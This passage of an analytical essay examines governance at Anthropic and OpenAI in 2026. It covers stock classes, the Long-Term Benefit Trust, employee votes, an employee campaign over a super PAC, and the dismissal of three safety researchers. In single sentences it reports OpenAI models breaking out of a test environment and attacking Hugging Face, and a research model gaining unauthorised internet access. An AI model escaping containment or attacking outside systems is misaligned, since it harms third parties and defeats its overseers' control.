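During the same week, the founders risked losing government business by refusing the Pentagon's demands, so they were still willing to lose money for their principles. They thought this sacrifice would achieve more than a pause, because refusing kept Claude out of two uses they objected to, whereas a pause would only let others build the same dangerous models first.

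### Departures in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards against misuse, resigned on 9 February, two weeks before the revision. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, where he described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter does not mention the policy, though he may well have known that a revision was coming.

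Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, also left that month to run the OpenAI team that prepares for severe risks from the company's models. His move to safety work at a competitor suggests that he was neither despairing about the field nor protesting against commercial AI.

The two people left before the revision, and neither gave it as a reason. Baron and colleagues' results suggest that a cluster of departures would come after such a change instead. By comparison, OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team in one week of May 2024.

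The difference has at least two possible explanations. Many safety researchers at Anthropic may have accepted Kaplan's and Karnofsky's reasoning, since their teams kept their leaders and their work. They also had a strong financial reason to wait, because an expected stock market listing would let them sell shares. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the period after November 2026, when staff could begin to sell.

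### Five classes of stock

The founders also relied on formal governance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's charter shortly before the listing. The trust already chose four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders chose two, and investors with preferred stock chose one. The charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. The founders had no special share, and employees had no vote of their own.

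The listing gave both groups new rights. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic calls the result "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The structure has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Special voting right | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
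| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's public benefit fund | None | Only where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company could issue the same number again without reducing the founders' 50.1%. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no general vote.

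### The founders' share

A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, so any four can control them. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and public investors then decide the matter. The founders therefore have a strong reason to stay united. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

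Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann is not a member of the founders' company. Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that people often call him a co-founder. In a general vote, though, he has only ordinary shares. Anthropic describes the seven members as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Everyone else who joined in the first months gained wealth and perhaps a senior job, but no lasting control.

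The founders also told investors how they would use their power. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in their letter to shareholders they promised to keep Claude free of advertising and reserved the option of moving more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. Their example was a model they had first withheld from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks.

Mowshowitz was less impressed, because he thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, which is consistent with February's policy revision. The founders have kept the power to put safety first at great expense, and public shareholders cannot stop them, but no rule requires them to use it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated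 Press report, quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell as saying that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be the check on the founders. It has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the offering. Trustees serve one-year terms, can be reappointed any number of times, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over management or strategy. They can give advice, but their main power is to choose directors.

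Paul Christiano, an early safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was one of the first trustees and stepped down in 2024 to work for the American government. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are experienced and independent, but none of them made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

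### What employees vote on

According to TechCrunch's account of the filing, which the Chinese news site ifeng summarised, the "certain limited matters" are decisions about one of the trust's four directors, the "designated" director. When the trust names someone to that seat, or wants to remove that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Zinner also reads the final prospectus as requiring extra approval for one trust seat.

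So employees can settle a dispute about one seat in seven, but they vote only if the trust acts and the committee objects. They have no vote on safety policy, on releases or on who may buy Claude. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for the company to create the class immediately before the offering closed, so employees had this right from the time the company went public.

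The filing's opening summary does not give the number of votes per employee or the majority required, both of which matter to early staff. If each employee except the seven founders had one vote, a payroll of 5,300 would mean 5,293 eligible voters. Assuming 15% attrition, about 700 of them, or 13%, would have been at the company at the end of 2024.

Extra votes for long service would still leave the early staff in a minority under any plausible rule. If each of those 700 had two votes and everyone else had one, the group would have 23% of the total. With three votes each, it would have 31%. They would need between six and seven votes each to match the 4,593 people who arrived later. To win a vote, the early staff would therefore have to persuade employees who joined in 2025 or 2026.

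The required majority could matter just as much. If the rule is a simple majority of votes cast and half of the employees vote, 1,324 votes are enough. If the rule is a majority of everyone eligible, 2,647 are needed, and not voting has the same effect as voting no. Either number would be much easier for a campaign to reach with the chief executive's support.

This ballot avoids many of the problems that Olson and Granovetter describe. Voting takes almost no effort, the result counts, and nobody has to be the first to sign. But only directors can call the vote, so employees can't use it to press a demand of their own.

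### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

TechCrunch's account supports Mowshowitz's view that they can, but only for one seat. One seat can be enough.

The founders' share elects three of the seven directors. The trust freely chooses three more, and the designated director is the seventh. If the trust tried to remove this director for becoming too close to the founders, the nominating committee could refuse and employees could vote to keep the director. The founders' three directors and the designated director would then form a four-to-three majority against the wishes of the trust, which was supposed to control the board.

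In a dispute over an appointment, however, the founders can't install their own candidate if the committee and the employees reject the trust's. The seat may stay empty while the trust looks for someone else, which leaves three directors on each side. Under the earlier charter, loops writes, the chief executive had the deciding vote when directors were evenly split. If that rule remained in force after the listing, an empty seat would also favour the founders.

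In October 2026, the trust had chosen only three of the six directors, short of a majority, because one of the board seats it fills had been vacant since May.

The founders need help because they have no Class E votes themselves, and the nominating committee, not the founders' company, decides whether to object. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used an exemption from the usual independence rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. But she alone is not a majority, and if the other members side with the trust, the question never reaches the staff. The trust can also replace its other three directors at any time. Mowshowitz's summary is therefore right about control of the board in some circumstances, but too broad if it means that founders and employees can reverse any decision the trust makes.

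Ordinary shareholders have another, much harder way to end the trust, which requires support from 85% of them. The founders may also choose to give up their own control in ten years.

TechCrunch compared the employee vote to the revolt that brought Altman back at OpenAI and suggested that Anthropic had turned such staff power into a formal right. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) also compares the listing with OpenAI's crisis and asks who could say no when profit and mission conflict. An important similarity is that in both cases employees have the most influence when they side with executives against the people appointed to oversee them.

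However, the new right is much narrower than the influence OpenAI's staff exerted. If four directors chosen by the trust voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's employees would have no formal vote and would have to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did. A group of employees also could not use their Class E stock to restore the old promise to pause against the founders' wishes.

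## 2026: how OpenAI staff pressed management, and what happened to dissenters

Anthropic's employees can vote on one disputed board seat, but OpenAI's staff have no comparable right. Those who disagreed with management in 2026 therefore argued internally, sought publicity and spent their own money. In June they got the company to issue a public statement. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and another safety employee resigned and criticised the company's culture in *The Atlantic*.

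### Reorganisations and the Preparedness team

While OpenAI hired thousands of people, its senior management kept changing. Parekh names Simo, Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser among the executives who were leaving by late August, as the company prepared to list its shares in 2027. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Dresser, a former head of Slack, had been chief revenue officer for eight months when Brockman called to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending.

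Safety work also got new leaders. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024, left the company. WIRED quotes Mark Chen, the chief research officer, as saying that OpenAI wanted safety work to be part of frontier-model development and to have an earlier, more direct role in launch decisions. OpenAI had given much the same reason for ending the Superalignment team. Mia Glaese would lead across research and safety, a role like Murati's after 2020.

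A dispute then broke out over the Preparedness team, which Scandinaro had left Anthropic to run. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody seems to have lost a job when the team was disbanded. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI called this streamlining before its listing.

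OpenAI rejected the *Financial Times* report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin. Its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Both sides describe nearly the same arrangement, in which several leaders each cover one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether it is still a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain has that view, but this depends on whether anyone working for Jain studies how the risks combine, and OpenAI did not say whether anyone does.

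### The campaign over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its network includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors. The network says it supports federal rules for AI and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the network ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for a federal law to override state AI laws.

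Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC $12.5 million. Fearn (2026) writes in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that this was half of what they had promised the wider network. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million. Together, these four supplied almost all of the $75.8 million that the super PAC had received by 30 June 2026.

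OpenAI itself gave nothing to super PACs. Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* describes a memo that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, sent to staff the week Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group campaigning for more regulation. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would not do the same, but that employees could support whomever they liked. He told Gold that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending.

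Some employees still had concerns. Lehane was one of several people who had advised on creating the super PAC Leading the Future. According to Transformer, people in AI policy circles think he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

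In May employees met Lehane and pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. An employee told Transformer that the meeting was tense.

On 1 June, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave employees a preview of a blog post, as Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. OpenAI published the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the same day. The company wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, candidate or campaign, and would be open about it if that policy changed. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for it, and objected to astroturfing, which is disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots movement.

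Several employees welcomed the post. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was happy with it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, found it useful because staff could now show it to congressional aides. To these employees, Brockman's donations were a problem partly because lawmakers might assume they shared his views.

### How much Brockman gave up

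In an article that the news site Semafor published on 2 October, Lovely draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with making Brockman back down. The retreat in the public statement was modest, whatever Brockman told colleagues on Slack. OpenAI did not promise that he would stop giving, ask for his money back or withhold the second half of the $50 million. Losing the Brockmans' support would have hurt the super PAC badly, since they had provided a third of its money.

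Much of the statement also repeated existing policy. Lehane had already told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not fund such groups and that employees could donate as they pleased. The new parts were an explicit denial that Leading the Future represented the company, criticism of astroturfing and a promise to be open about any future change. These cost OpenAI no money, though they could embarrass its president.

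They could also embarrass OpenAI if they were incomplete. The company left out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, the same confusion that employees had complained about. Days after the statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

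A change in OpenAI's lobbying may have been worth more to these employees, because a safety law, unlike a blog post, can impose real costs on the company. In the weeks after they objected to the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger safety bill in the same state. Transformer notes that many safety-minded employees might welcome the change, but the timing alone cannot show that they caused it. OpenAI had its own reason to accept state laws, which it had come to see as a model for federal rules. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, but only after it had passed.

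Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* treats the June statement as a response to publicity, which doesn't rule out employee pressure. Lehane, the executive whom employees were pressing, told reporters around this time that he was displeased with some of the super PAC's activities, so he was prepared to say something they were asking for, at least about tactics.

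The campaign did not visibly weaken Brockman. By August he was running more of the company's daily operations, and in November The Information described him as pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity work and a "showdown" over AI safety.

### Seven donors, one large gift

In July, *Wired* reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Its founders created it partly to counter the network that Brockman backs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of this. Gabriel Wu, a researcher, and the alignment researchers Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. The other three donors had not yet appeared in public filings.

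Cerón Uribe told *Wired* that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Fearn counts at least $428,000 in other political gifts from Cerón Uribe, including $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Bores narrowly lost a congressional primary, although groups that favour safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him.

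Few researchers could have afforded gifts like these before OpenAI's shares became so valuable. Growth had made employees rich enough to oppose their own president in public, but it had made him much richer. The Brockmans had given Leading the Future about $116 for every dollar the seven gave to Guardrails.

People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. The total doesn't show how many people donated. Eight people could account for all of it if each gave the three candidates $28,000, as Cerón Uribe did.

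It is unclear how many employees joined the wider campaign, and Transformer does not report how many were at the May meeting. Its report and Fearn's name five people: Cerón Uribe, Jain, Steele, Wolfe and Wu. All five have technical jobs, and at least three have worked on alignment or on reducing harm. Others may have argued on Slack without becoming known outside the company, but even a hundred participants would have been about 2% of the staff.

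How long they had worked at OpenAI is harder to establish. If Cerón Uribe did all four years of his safety research there, he joined before ChatGPT's release. But he was opposing one of the company's founders, so the dispute did not set early employees against newcomers.

Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's staff felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That was a fair reading in July, since Altman had not publicly responded to the donations and OpenAI's policy allowed them.

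### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had co-written the company's safety strategy and was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on tests of whether models behave as intended. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

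None of them had been at OpenAI throughout its growth. Wang had been an intern in 2019 but returned only in 2025. Balesni had been a founding member of the research group Apollo in 2023, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had hired people at least as committed to safety as many of those who left in 2024, as one would expect from the mixing example when a firm chooses such recruits.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose the details. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The Associated Press quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were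 not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they had heard:

- **Korbak** says that managers told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that OpenAI was still drawing up its policies for the investigation while it was going on, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.
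- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

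All three denied leaking to The Information for its 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models. They said the article had undermined their own work.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three can describe only their own conduct and what managers told them. A company that trusts safety researchers with its most sensitive secrets has good reason to act if they misuse those secrets. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who do not know what conduct led to it.

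Korbak and the other dismissed researchers mainly argued that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. Among other things, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see.

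Their claim about fear is plausible but hard to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to say so in public. Forlini found that the argument was continuing inside OpenAI a week after the news broke, which suggests that not all staff had fallen silent. Wang called on employees to "take a stand now", but nothing on the scale of the November 2023 letter followed. The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that hundreds of employees had posted during the 2023 crisis. The slogan was a credible threat then, when nearly everyone was ready to leave. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

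### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* and called OpenAI's culture "broken". He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had also led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). No report links his resignation to the three dismissals.

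Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". A rough headcount estimate supports this. He joined around April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI had roughly 400 people. With attrition of 15% a year, about 226 of them would have remained by October 2026. That is 5% of the March 2026 headcount and a smaller share of the larger October headcount.

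Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the main passages of the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where careful planning and several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

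He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. OpenAI had hired thousands of people in that time, so if his experience was typical, the company had chosen not to recruit much from industries experienced in preventing rare disasters. Harrison and Carroll would call this selection. A larger staff could have strengthened OpenAI's safety norms if it had included people from those industries in positions of authority.

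Robinson also wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. He answered that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. French-Owen had described the same pace more fondly in 2025. That pace is another reason a long-serving employee can lack influence, since even people with good access to management need time to prepare a proposal and win support. Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

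OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the security of its research and testing, expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training. It also said that it paused training or held back models when necessary. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one such pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that management would accept a delay, but it followed a failure, so it also fits Robinson's description of trial and error.

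Robinson had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone. His account is one person's view of a large company, but it carries some weight because he wrote OpenAI's safety reports and criticised the company's habits without accusing particular colleagues.

### Size, publicity or scarce skill

OpenAI had thousands of employees both in June, when staff won something, and in the autumn, when three researchers lost their jobs, so its size cannot explain the different outcomes. The number of participants does not explain much either. The table shows participation in each joint action by OpenAI staff in 2026 as a percentage of the March headcount of 4,500. Headcount probably rose after March, so the later percentages are likely to be slightly too high.

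| Action | OpenAI participants | Share of 4,500 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: "We Will Not Be Divided" | 93 | 2% | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon |
| May and June: pressure over Leading the Future | Unknown | Unknown | Public statement of distance |
| By July: gifts to Guardrails Alliance | 7 | 0.2% | No public response from Altman |
| July: *Pacing the Frontier* | 394 | 9% | OpenAI expressed support |

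In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. One published version had 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, more than four times the number who had signed the February letter.

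Signing was safe for them because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also signed, and the request was addressed to a government. OpenAI itself said that the world might at some point need to pace the development of AI, according to a statement in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In Granovetter's terms, people with high thresholds could sign because their bosses had signed first. Of these four actions, the February letter asked for the biggest concession, refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it failed.

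Publicity helped in June because management could satisfy its critics with a blog post, and because nobody at OpenAI wanted to answer for a super PAC's tactics in an election year. The dismissals also drew plenty of attention, but to reverse them OpenAI would have had to admit that it had wrongly accused three people, or take back employees it said it no longer trusted. The researchers' public warning that OpenAI might drop METR may still have made it harder for the company to do so quietly.

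Scarce skill is also an incomplete explanation. Alignment researchers were prominent in the June campaign, and OpenAI would have found it hard to replace them. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni also had rare expertise, which will probably get them other jobs, and OpenAI still dismissed them while it was dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face incident. A specialist has much more bargaining power when colleagues with the same skills would leave too, but these three each faced separate allegations.

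What the employees did seems to matter more. Donors and critics of the super PAC were using a freedom that OpenAI had granted in writing, and they could make their case without revealing company secrets. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators handle confidential information every day, and if the rules for sharing it are vague, management can decide afterwards that someone broke them. American labour law protects joint action but offers little certainty to one researcher in a dispute about confidential information. The researchers therefore asked for written procedures, which would give them the kind of protection the donors already had.

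OpenAI kept some of the work of the researchers it lost. In its November post, it announced that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Wang had helped lead the programme behind such cases, but she had been dismissed weeks earlier and was no longer there to object if managers accepted a weak one.
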